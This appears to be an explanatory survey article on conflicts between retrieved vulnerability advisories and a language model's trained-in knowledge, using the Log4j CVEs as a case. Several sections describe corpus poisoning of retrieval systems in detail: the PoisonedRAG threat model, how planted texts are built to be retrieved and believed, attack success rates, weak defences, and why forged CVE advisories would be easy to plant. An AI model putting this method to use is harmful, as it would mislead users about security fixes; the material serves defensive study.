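# Knowledge conflicts between retrieved vulnerability data and a model's trained-in knowledge

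## Two sources for an answer about a vulnerability

A language model can draw on two sources to answer a question about a software vulnerability. The first is its trained-in knowledge, which is whatever it can state from its weights alone. Researchers call this parametric knowledge or parametric memory. The model may also have retrieved text, which is documents that a program fetched for the question and placed in the prompt. A knowledge conflict occurs when the retrieved text contradicts the answer the model would give without it. Vulnerability data are a natural place to look for such conflicts because the facts about a vulnerability often change after publication. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that more than 30,000 of some 200,000 entries changed in ten years.

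### CVE records and advisories

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is the public entry for one vulnerability. Its identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228, lets vendors, researchers and scanning tools refer to the same flaw by the same name. An advisory is a notice in which a vendor, software project or database operator tells users which versions have the flaw, how severe it is and how to fix it. The same organisation often writes both. For example, the Apache Software Foundation assigns CVE identifiers for flaws in its own software and publishes advisories about them.

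Four facts in these documents matter most to a user. An administrator needs the affected versions to determine whether a machine is at risk, and the fixed version to know what to install. The severity score usually follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines a few ratings, such as how hard the attack is and what damage it does, into a number up to 10. Exploitation status records whether attackers are using the flaw. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws with evidence of such use and sets dates by which federal agencies must deal with them. CISA (2021) added CVE-2021-44228 on 10 December 2021, the day its record appeared, with a deadline two weeks later.

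That record, MITRE's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), has several authors. Apache wrote the description and the list of versions, and last edited them in April 2023. CISA added a score of 10 and an exploitation status of "active", and was still updating its part in October 2025. The record also contradicts itself about version 2.15.0, which Apache's description includes among the affected versions but its structured list marks as unaffected. A model with the whole record in its prompt could give either answer and quote the record in support.

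### How the Log4j facts changed

Log4j is a logging library that developers have built into thousands of Java programs. Before December 2021, it interpreted certain expressions in the text it logged, including some that used JNDI, Java's naming and directory service, to fetch an object from a server. An attacker who could get text into a log, for instance by typing it into a form, could therefore make the program load and run code from a server the attacker chose. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. According to the US government's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022), Apache brought its fix forward after the flaw became public on WeChat and Twitter, and released version 2.15.0 on 10 December.

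The fix was incomplete, and researchers who were now examining Log4j closely found further flaws. The table takes its scores from the Apache Software Foundation's advisory page, *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*, and its dates from the foundation's *Release notes*. The date for 2.15.0 comes from the Review Board instead, because the release notes give 6 December, when Apache had only tagged a release candidate.

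| Version (Java 8) | Released | Flaw it addressed | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 December 2021 | CVE-2021-44228, remote code execution | 10.0 |
| 2.16.0 | 13 December 2021 | CVE-2021-45046, at first denial of service, then remote code execution | 3.7, then 9.0 |
| 2.17.0 | 17 December 2021 | CVE-2021-45105, denial of service | 5.9 |
| 2.17.1 | 27 December 2021 | CVE-2021-44832, remote code execution by someone who can already edit the logging configuration | 6.6 |

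So the right answer to "which version of Log4j should I install?" changed three times in seventeen days. It also depended on the user's version of Java, because Apache issued separate fixes for Java 6 and Java 7.

CVE-2021-45046, the flaw left in 2.15.0, is the clearest case of a corrected advisory. On 14 December, Apache described it as a way to crash a program under certain non-default settings and gave it a score of 3.7. Researchers then found that an attacker could also use it to leak information and run code, so Apache raised the score to 9.0 and changed the title to match. Apache changed its ratings for loss of confidentiality and loss of integrity from none to high. It still rated the attack as one carried out over the network that is difficult and needs no privileges.

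The correction reached the databases in stages. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, keeps a log of edits to each entry. In NIST's *CVE-2021-45046*, the log shows the description changing from denial of service to remote code execution on 20 December. SolarWinds' *JNDI Lookup Functionality Associated with Log4j Vulnerability*, a software vendor's notice to its customers, dates NIST's change of score to 21 December. If both dates are right, the entry for a time described remote code execution but still had a score of 3.7. The log also shows that NIST's first machine-readable range of affected versions ended just before 2.15.0, so it left out the release whose faulty fix the entry describes. NIST later extended the range to everything below 2.16.0, apart from the patched Java 7 release.

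Some corrections narrowed the reported scope of the flaw. Apache had told users that a second kind of logging pattern also exposed them to CVE-2021-45046, and later withdrew this as a mistake, but the NVD description still includes the pattern. Apache also withdrew advice. It had offered people who could not upgrade a setting that turned off the dangerous lookups, and it now lists that setting under "Older (discredited) mitigation measures", but the notes for release 2.15.0 still include it as a recommended workaround. The exploitation status changed last, when CISA (2023) added CVE-2021-45046 to its catalogue on 1 May 2023, more than sixteen months after publication.

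Outdated information stays online beside the corrected version, sometimes on the same organisation's website. The Apache Software Foundation's post *Apache Log4j CVEs*, still online in March 2026, advises readers to update to 2.16.0 and describes CVE-2021-45046 as a denial-of-service flaw. The post links to the current advisory page, but a program that copies only the post's text into a collection gets an official Apache statement that has been wrong since December 2021. People had trouble with this well before language models were involved, and the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that responders struggled to find authoritative information on what to do.

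### The training cutoff and retrieval

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data stop. A model whose data ended on 16 December 2021 would recommend Log4j 2.16.0 and call CVE-2021-45046 a minor denial-of-service flaw, and both answers would have been right that day. Developers cannot retrain a model each time a record changes, and Zhou and colleagues note that the CVE database changes within hours. A later cutoff only partly helps, because the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include both the corrected advisory and many articles from the week before the correction.

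The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents from a collection and the model then writes its answer from them.

1. Indexing. The program splits the collection into passages and stores each in searchable form, often as a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.
2. Retrieval. When a question arrives, the program scores the passages against it and keeps the k best, where k is a small number such as five.
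3. Generation. The program puts those k passages into the prompt with the question, and the model writes the answer.

The second step is hard with CVE data because neighbouring identifiers often belong to related flaws with nearly the same wording, so a search by meaning, which compares vectors, easily returns the wrong record. Zhou and colleagues therefore give vectors only a quarter of the weight in their retriever and give the rest to BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. BM25 scores each word of the question that occurs in a passage, multiplies that score by a factor for how rare the word is, and adds up the results. For a word found in n of N passages, the factor is log((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1). In a collection of 200,000 passages, an identifier that occurs in just one has a factor of about 11.8, against 0.7 for a word that occurs in half of them. The passage with the right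 identifier will therefore nearly always rank first.

The formula measures how well the words match, with an adjustment for length. It does not account for whether a document is true or when it was written. Apache's current advisory and its outdated post both contain the string CVE-2021-45046, and a forgery would contain it too.

### What counts as a knowledge conflict

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, define a knowledge conflict in measurable terms. Let M be the model and q a question. The closed-book answer M(q) is the model's reply when the prompt contains only the question, and it serves as the measure of trained-in knowledge. A text c conflicts with that knowledge if it contradicts M(q). The experimenter then puts c and q into the prompt together and classifies the new response, M(c, q), as following the text if it agrees with c, holding to memory if it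 agrees with M(q), and neither otherwise.

A model might answer 3.7 when asked closed-book, "What is the CVSS score of CVE-2021-45046?" Apache's current advisory gives a score of 9.0, which conflicts with that answer. If the model is given the advisory and asked again, a response of 9.0 matches the advisory, and a response of 3.7 matches the model's trained-in knowledge. A response of 7.5, or one that reports both scores without choosing, counts as neither.

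Under this definition, a conflict is between a text and a particular model. The same advisory creates no conflict for a model that already answers 9.0, or for one that says it does not know, because neither has an answer for the advisory to contradict. An experimenter who skips the closed-book question cannot tell whether a model gave up a belief or never had it. The classes also record only where an answer came from, not whether it is correct, as Bae and colleagues state explicitly. Keeping the remembered answer is a mistake when the text is Apache's correction but the right response when the text is a forgery.

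To make sure each text contradicts the model, they build it from the model's own closed-book answer. If the model names the capital of a country, they write a text that gives a different city; if the model solves a Python exercise with a certain function, they write that the function is deprecated. Their material covers capitals, Olympic gold medallists and programming exercises, but no vulnerability records. The definition also applies to CVE data, but there is no reason to assume that the rates people measure on capitals and medallists do.

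The share of conflicts in which the model adopts the retrieved claim over its closed-book answer is the context-following rate. ("Context" is the literature's usual word for text supplied in the prompt.)

Retrieved texts can also conflict with each other. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey, distinguishes this from a conflict between a text and the model's trained-in knowledge. Its example of the latter is a model whose trained-in knowledge has Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services and which receives a passage stating that Matt Garman has held the post since June 2024. Its examples of conflicts between texts come from the web, and it cites a finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return contradictory evidence. Apache's outdated post and its current advisory page conflict in this way. Conflicts between texts are relevant to conflicts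 between text and trained-in knowledge mainly when an attacker's document appears in the same prompt as true ones.

Attackers can arrange that by corpus poisoning, which means adding false documents to a collection so that a system retrieving from it gives a chosen wrong answer. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. The ASR can differ widely from the context-following rate, though the two are easily confused. Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions and the retriever fetches the planted document for 90 of them. For 40 of the 90, the model has a correct closed-book answer, which it abandons for the planted one in 20 cases. For the other 50, it has no closed-book answer and always repeats the planted claim. The ASR is 70% (70 of 100), while the context-following rate is 50% (20 of 40). Most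 of the attacker's successes, 50 of the 70, come from questions for which the model had no closed-book answer.

### Two opposite errors

A system that answers from both sources can accept a false document or disregard a correct one. Suppose a model learned in training that CVE-2021-45046 scores 9.0, and the retriever returns a planted notice saying that Apache has reviewed the flaw and lowered its score back to 3.7. The model makes the first error if it answers 3.7. If it had instead learned the original score of 3.7 and the retriever returned Apache's real correction to 9.0, answering 3.7 would be the second error.

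In both cases the user gets the same wrong number and may well leave a flaw that permits remote code execution near the bottom of the list of things to fix. Training a model to defer more to retrieved text should reduce the second error, but it also makes the planted notice more effective. Training it to rely more on its trained-in knowledge has the reverse effect. The two notices are also hard to tell apart by their wording, since each describes an earlier score as mistaken and replaces it with a new one.

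## The view that models defer too readily to retrieved text

Researchers who study corpus poisoning worry mostly that models will accept false documents. They think a language model defers to retrieved text so much that anyone who can get a document into the prompt can largely choose the answer. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAG system as one that treats every retrieved passage as trustworthy by default. The evidence for this view comes from experiments in which models dropped answers they had just given, and from attacks on whole RAG systems. Nearly all of it involves general question answering, and very little involves security data.

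### Models that abandon an answer they know

Earlier experimenters had found the opposite. When they took a passage that agreed with the model and replaced the key name, the model kept its original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that this happened because the altered passages were incoherent. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a text about the American capital, the text still mentions the Washington Monument, so a model can easily disregard it. They therefore had a language model write each contradicting passage from scratch.

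1. Eliciting the answer. They asked the model a question closed-book, along with the background that supported its answer. They discarded the questions it could not answer but kept those it answered wrongly, because a wrong belief is also stored in the weights.
2. Writing the counter-evidence. They picked a different answer of the same type, such as another person, and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage in support of it.
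3. Checking the passages. A separate classifier confirmed that each passage really supported its answer. The classifier was right in 99% of 200 examples that they checked by hand.
4. Checking the belief. They showed the model its own background text and asked again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, since the belief could not have been firm.

For ChatGPT, this left 7,947 of the 14,267 questions in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. The model then had to choose between its remembered answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain". When the prompt contained two passages contradicting the remembered answer and none supporting it, ChatGPT kept that answer in 3.7% of the cases where it chose one of the two answers. It adopted the contradicting answer in the other 96.3%, which appears to be the 96% that later papers quote. GPT-4 adopted the contradicting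 answer in 91% of such cases, Google's PaLM 2 in 84% and the small open model Llama 2 7B in 97%.

The 96% figure, however, combines false claims that ChatGPT accepted with corrections it was right to accept, so it doesn't measure how often the model was deceived. ChatGPT's closed-book answers to PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right (44.4% against 44.6%), and where an answer was wrong, the contradicting passage gave the true one. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that receptiveness can both mislead a model and correct it. They also found that models were much more resistant when the prompt also included a passage supporting their memory, a result that proponents of the opposing view rely on.

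Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tested each model only on facts it had answered correctly, so wrong beliefs could not explain deference to the text. They also told the models to combine the text with their own knowledge. Even so, when the text contradicted the fact, few of the six models answered from memory in more than 10% of cases. The exception was OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Telling the models to trust their own knowledge in a conflict nearly doubled the share of answers from memory, but that share seldom passed 60% for scientific and factual questions under any instruction.

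Retrieved text can also stop models from giving answers they know when it doesn't contradict them. Cheng and colleagues gave models between one and four passages that were irrelevant to the question. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o then answered "unknown" 50% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 55% and Qwen 2 7B 81%, although each had answered the same questions correctly without the passages. The rate for o1 was 6%. When the models were instructed to write down what they knew before answering, the rate fell below 5% for all six. The knowledge was therefore still available, and the models had apparently searched the text for an answer and responded "unknown" when it contained none.

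*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites this work as showing that models disregard a known answer in over 60% of cases across three domains of knowledge, whether or not the text is relevant, but Cheng and colleagues give that figure for scientific knowledge only. Their other results still support the general point. However, replacing a known answer with "unknown" is a different failure from giving a false one, and an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer gains nothing from an "unknown".

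Cheng and colleagues speculate that models fail to use their trained-in knowledge because of the later stages of training, where the examples tend to call for an answer from a supplied text or from memory, and rarely for a combination of the two. They did not test this explanation.

### The threat model of corpus poisoning

Corpus poisoning exploits this deference. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the largest single topic in research on RAG security, accounting for 28.4% of the literature. Later researchers most often rerun the attack from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which also sets out a threat model describing what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

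The attacker chooses a target question and a false answer, and wants the system to give that answer to anyone who asks the question. The attacker cannot read the collection or inspect or query the language model, and can only add a few texts to the collection, for instance by editing a Wikipedia page, publishing a website that a crawler will pick up or, for an insider, writing in a company's internal knowledge base. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

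In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither see the retriever's parameters nor send it queries. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the parameters, which is realistic when a system uses a retriever that anyone can download.

In corpus poisoning, the attacker plants a document containing a false statement of fact, without changing the model's weights or training data. The document may look exactly like an ordinary one. In prompt injection, by contrast, the retrieved text contains an instruction for the model to carry out. Zou and colleagues note that existing detectors reliably catch injected instructions, which gives an attacker a reason to prefer false facts.

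*PoisonedRAG* assumes that the attacker knows the question in advance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups it with other attacks on fixed questions and finds that 31 of 64 attack papers have broader targets, such as all future questions about a topic.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

Zou and colleagues first write the attack as an optimisation problem. Let D be the collection, Γ the set of planted texts, and Q₁ to Qₘ the target questions with target answers R₁ to Rₘ. The attacker wants the Γ that maximises the share of questions for which

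LLM(Qᵢ, top-k texts for Qᵢ from D ∪ Γ) = Rᵢ.

The attacker cannot solve this directly because they can access neither D nor the model. Zou and colleagues therefore derive two conditions that each planted text should meet on its own. The retrieval condition requires the text to be similar enough to the question to be among the k texts the retriever returns. The generation condition requires a model that receives only this text to give the target answer.

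On Natural Questions, a set of real questions put to Google, texts made only to resemble the question were always retrieved, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 3%. Texts that contained only the false claim had an ASR of 69%, because the retriever returned about half of them. Texts that did both had an ASR of 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the retriever returned 99% of the texts that contained only the false claim, and the ASR was 100%. A passage about the right subject sometimes resembles the question closely enough to be retrieved without any added text.

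The two conditions can also conflict, since the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no claim. Each planted text therefore has one part for each condition. A language model drafts the false claim in about 30 words, and the attacker tests whether a model that reads only this draft gives the target answer. Producing a draft that passed took between one and three attempts on average. For the other part, the black-box version uses the question's wording, while the white-box version uses the retriever's parameters to find words that raise the similarity score.

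Attackers gained little from access to the retriever's parameters, so keeping the retriever secret is weak protection. With PaLM 2, the attack success rate on Natural Questions was 97% in both the black-box and white-box settings. On HotpotQA, it was 99% in the black-box setting and 94% in the white-box one.

### What PoisonedRAG found in 2024

Zou and colleagues used three question sets, each with its own collection of texts: Natural Questions with 2.7 million, HotpotQA with 5.2 million, and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages, with 8.8 million. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and had GPT-4 invent a false answer to each. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. With five planted texts per question, the black-box attack success rate for PaLM 2 was 97%, 99% and 91% on the three sets. Across all eight models they tested,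 it ranged from 88% to 99%.

These numbers made the paper famous, but they depend on how many texts the attacker planted. The attacker planted five texts per question and the retriever returned five, so planted texts made up 96% of what the model read on Natural Questions. This was close to the situation in which Xie and colleagues had shown that a model adopts a claim, where it sees no competing evidence. When Zou and colleagues allowed only one of the five retrieved texts to be planted, the ASR fell to between 44% and 54%. That is still high given that the other four texts were not the attacker's, and later work such as *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text.

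The prompt also encouraged deference by telling the model to answer from the retrieved texts and to say that it did not know if they lacked the answer. Developers have good reasons to write such prompts, but the ASR then partly measures how well a model follows instructions. The ASR also does not show how many of the correct answers the model already knew, so it cannot be used as a context-following rate.

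The scoring was also generous, counting any response that contained the target answer as a success. In one such response, GPT-4 attributed the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* to John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When people judged the responses instead, GPT-4's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, so the effect was small in the original experiment, though it was larger in a later one.

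An operator would have trouble noticing the attack. The black-box texts turned up for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers. Zou and colleagues tried four defences:

- Rewording the question before the search lowered the ASR from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.
- Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, could not separate planted texts from genuine ones. A language model had written the false claims, so they were fluent.
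- Removing duplicates had no effect, because each planted text had different wording.
- Retrieving 50 texts instead of five helped most, but the ASR on HotpotQA was still 41% with about 10% of the texts planted. It also makes each answer more expensive, and the attacker can respond by planting more.

Self-RAG and CRAG, two RAG designs that assess retrieved texts before using them, still had black-box rates of 73% to 87%. They mainly check whether a text is relevant to the question, which planted texts are. A later section covers defences from 2025 and 2026.

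### Later replications

Munir and colleagues reran the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo with five planted texts and 50 retrieved ones. The attack success rate was 64–87%, below the original rates, and correct answers fell from 74–82% to 13–33%. Their HotpotQA rate of 87% is far above the 41% that Zou and colleagues reported for 50 texts. Munir and colleagues used a different model. They also used a subset of Wikipedia in which the retriever seldom put a relevant passage among the top five, so the planted texts may have had less competition.

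Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, attacked Llama 3 8B with one planted text per question and first counted every response that contained the target answer. They then had another language model judge whether each response endorsed that answer or only mentioned it, for instance while rejecting it. Counting only endorsements lowered the attack's success rate from 64% to 42% on Natural Questions and from 60% to 35% on HotpotQA, where a further 9% of responses were too unclear to judge. More than a third of the apparent successes were therefore not clear endorsements.

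| Test | Model | Planted texts | Texts retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, standard attack | PaLM 2 | 5 | 5 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Zou and colleagues, one planted text in the prompt | PaLM 2 | 1 | 5 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| Munir and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 50 | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Dahal and Xiong, target answer appears | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 5 | 64% | 60% | not tested |
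| Dahal and Xiong, target answer endorsed | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 5 | 42% | 35% | not tested |

Attack success also depends on the choice of questions. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard sets and much less well on the expanded ones. Other researchers have reproduced the attack, but a success rate above 90% is a result for a prompt full of planted text.

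### Why vulnerability data may be more exposed

Zou and colleagues list cybersecurity among the fields where such attacks would do serious harm, but they did not test it. Vulnerability data is probably an easier target than Wikipedia.

An attacker has to anticipate the question, and questions about vulnerabilities are unusually predictable. Questions about the first Log4j flaw, for example, very often include the identifier CVE-2021-44228. Keyword search favours passages that contain that string, so a forged advisory meets the retrieval condition by including it. Rewording the question would be even less effective as a defence than it was in 2024, because the new wording has to keep the identifier.

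But the identifier also retrieves the genuine record, so a single forgery would usually compete with at least one true document. The 44% to 54% that Zou and colleagues found for one planted text in five is therefore a better guide than their 97%. The higher figure is relevant if the attacker plants several documents, or if the vulnerability is so obscure that hardly anyone has written about it.

Getting a document into the collection may not be hard. Only authorised organisations can write CVE records, but a system that retrieves only those records will miss early news, workarounds and exploit reports. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, point out that collections often include public web pages, third-party crawls and user uploads, and that an attacker may need to control only one paragraph or page. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 involve poisoning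 the source material, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers work mainly by protecting it.

The hardest part of the problem is that retrieval is meant to make a model defer to the text it retrieves. Zhurekbay and colleagues note that the behaviour that lets a model use fresh information also lets a planted passage override the model's trained-in knowledge.

Two further results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that vulnerability facts would be easy to displace. Models kept their own answer least often when a text added a new property to something they already knew about, usually in fewer than 10% of such cases. Many security updates have this form, such as a notice that attackers have begun to use a known flaw. Models also kept their own answer much more often on popular subjects than on obscure ones, and most vulnerabilities are obscure. These results come from tests on biology and trivia,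 so they apply to vulnerabilities only by analogy. Tests that give a model the wrong CVE record are closer to the real case, and belong with the question of how much models remember about individual vulnerabilities.

### The objection that the tests used trivia and old models

Critics can fairly say that the best-known results come from trivia questions and long-replaced models. Results from PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are poor evidence about current systems, and the behaviour of o1 suggests that models trained to reason may resist false text better. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared single-document attacks on eight models and found that success depended strongly on the model. They suggest that a passage which merely asserts a false answer may work on cheaper models but less well on the most capable ones, which check claims against their own knowledge more aggressively.

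The point about trivia is the weaker part of the objection. Like the questions in these tests, "What is the CVSS score of CVE-2021-45046?" has one short answer that a document can state in a sentence. If retrieved text overrides a model's knowledge of obscure facts more readily than of popular ones, trivia about well-known people and places would understate the danger.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of the five models followed a single document in 94% to 100% of cases, and did so almost as often when they had high confidence in the fact as when they had low confidence. The *InceptionRAG* attack (2026), which spreads false evidence over several documents, succeeded more often against larger models, apparently because they were better at combining the evidence.

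*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) comes closest to answering both parts of the objection, since it includes a collection of security questions and answers and tests models from early 2026. Its attack succeeded in 46.7% of trials on GPT-5.3, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on Llama 4. These rates can't be compared directly with those of *PoisonedRAG*, because the attack also tried to pass on malicious instructions, but they show that the problem persists in newer models. They also vary too much between models to support a general claim that language models defer to whatever they retrieve.

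On the security collection itself, the attack's overall success rate was only 11.1%. The attack needed the retriever to return its documents together, which happened 44.4% of the time, so much of the protection came from the retriever rather than the model's judgement. That protection would probably be weaker for a question containing a CVE identifier, since every planted document could contain the identifier too.

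## The view that models cling to what they learned in training

Other researchers worry about the opposite error, in which a model has the right document in its prompt but still gives the answer it learned in training. A corrected vulnerability advisory could then reach the prompt without changing the model's answer. The early evidence came from small question-answering models, and the strong form of the claim has not held up well since. A narrower form has held up, and it applies fairly directly to advisories. The evidence comes from general question answering, reading tasks and programming exercises, not from vulnerability records.

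### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by replacing every occurrence of a question's answer in the accompanying passage with another answer of the same type (person, place, organisation, date or number). One edited passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

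They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. Let p_o be the share of edited passages for which the model gave the original answer, and p_s the share for which it gave the substitute. The memorisation ratio is then

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

The ratio leaves out responses that matched neither answer, which were common. Longpre and colleagues also inferred what the model remembered from its training data instead of asking it the questions closed-book, so their ratio is only a rough counterpart of the context-following rate.

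The main model was Google's T5, further trained on one of two question sets. The version trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer for up to 20% of edited passages. The version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so for up to 75%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* summarises the result as seven models ignoring the document about 47% of the time on average. The text of the 2021 paper gives no such average, and the results vary too much for one number to describe them.

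Most of the variation depended on whether the answer had appeared in that further training. In the Natural Questions version, the memorisation ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers were in the training set and 1.5% on those whose answers were not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models stick to answers they were trained to give, but weak evidence that they stick to everything they learned. The details of a famous vulnerability may be closer to those trained answers, since they will have appeared many times in the training data.

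Two further results suggest why the model ignored the passages. The ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on familiar answers as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, presumably because larger models memorise more. It also rose when Longpre and colleagues trained the model with a worse retriever. The more often passages contain the answer during training, the more a model learns to rely on them.

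As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer, and the ratio on familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Such training also makes planted documents more effective. The researchers suggested that without it, a model's tendency to keep its learned answers may partly protect a system against obviously false ones.

### The objection that edited passages make no sense

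Xie and colleagues, whose fluent counter-evidence easily changed ChatGPT's answers, objected that swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the old answer. In the 2021 paper, human raters found the substitute a grammatical fit in 84% of edited passages, against 98% for the originals, and they picked out the expected answer in 82% of cases, against 91%. People could usually read the edited passages as intended, although a grammatical passage can still be absurd.

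Models are also less likely to return a remembered answer when they are given more passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models given many passages, all edited to support the same substitute answer, returned the remembered answer in 2% to 15% of cases. When only some of the passages had been edited, the models tended to give the original answer. A collection that holds one corrected advisory and several outdated copies would resemble the second case.

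Edited documents can still make recent models reason less accurately. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced varying proportions of the real names in documents with fictitious ones, checked that each document stayed consistent with its own rules, and tested models on reasoning tasks about the documents. For models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell as the proportion rose towards half, then partly recovered when every name was fictitious. The paper attributes the low point to conflict between what the models remember and what the text states about entities they still recognise. A corrected advisory is similarly mixed, since it changes one or two facts about a familiar product and leaves the rest alone. But lower accuracy on these reasoning tasks doesn't mean that the models repeated remembered answers.

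### What happens with real documents

The better reply to the objection is to use real documents instead of invented ones. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) did this in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They looked for questions that a model gets wrong and gave it a real passage containing the right answer. A model with stale knowledge is in the same situation when it is given a corrected advisory. They sorted the questions in three stages.

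1. Closed-book answers. They asked each question without its passage and recorded the model's answer.
2. Filtering. They removed correct answers, using a trained classifier that recognises when two differently worded answers mean the same. A second classifier removed answers that the passage did not contradict, such as ones that were merely too broad.
3. Answers with the passage. They asked the remaining questions again with the passage in the prompt, and recorded whether the model gave the correct answer, kept its old one or gave a different wrong one.

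In one example, a model's trained-in answer was that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the passage gave the disease as cholera. The questions came from six standard sets, and the models were Llama 2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The filtering left between 2,555 and 7,007 conflicts per set for Llama 2 7B.

The models rarely kept the old answer. Llama 2 7B did so in 0.4% to 3.4% of conflicts, depending on the question set, and Mixtral in 0.1% to 6.2%. GPT-3.5 reached 12% on one set but averaged 3.5%. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral each gave the correct answer about 77% of the time, and most of their other answers were marked as new wrong answers. Many of these were not serious errors. The researchers read 100 of Mixtral's by hand and found that 42 had the wrong format and 23 were correct. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring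 retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the view.

These figures may overstate how readily models would follow an advisory that contradicts their training. The prompts told them to take the answer from the passage, and every prompt held a single relevant passage that contained it. Many of the wrong closed-book answers were also probably guesses. A model that answers "malaria" may have learned little about Tesla's illness, whereas a model that recommends an old version of Log4j may have seen that recommendation hundreds of times in training. Llama 2 7B kept its old answer most often on TriviaQA and SearchQA, where its closed-book answers were also most accurate (66% and 73% correct). This is only weak evidence that better-learned answers are harder to override, because the passages in those sets differ in other ways too.

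### When the correction repeats the old answer

Kortukov and colleagues found that in the few cases where a model did not update its answer, the passage often mentioned the model's wrong answer. One question asked who the main performer was at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model still answered Beyoncé. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 5% to 28% of all conflicts, depending on the dataset, but in 32% to 88% of those where the model kept it. They call this pattern parametric bias.

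This correlation could arise because passages that mention several candidates are harder to read, so the researchers themselves added the wrong answer to the end of passages, after the words "Unrelated text". A human reader would have ignored the addition. The table shows how often two of the models kept their old answer before and after it.

| Question set | Llama 2 7B, original passage | Llama 2 7B, wrong answer added | GPT-3.5, original passage | GPT-3.5, wrong answer added |
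|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% | 7.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 21.5% |
| SearchQA | 2.2% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 7.3% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The rate rose in every case. The reverse test, blanking out part of the wrong answer where it occurred naturally, lowered the rate by less than three percentage points. Some of those responses turned into different wrong answers, so poor reading explains part of the problem. The larger model was somewhat less affected, with the addition raising the rate by an average of 4.8 points for Llama 2 70B and 7.9 for the 7B version. Further training on the question sets reduced the 7B increase to 4.3 points. Putting worked examples in the prompt did not remove the bias.

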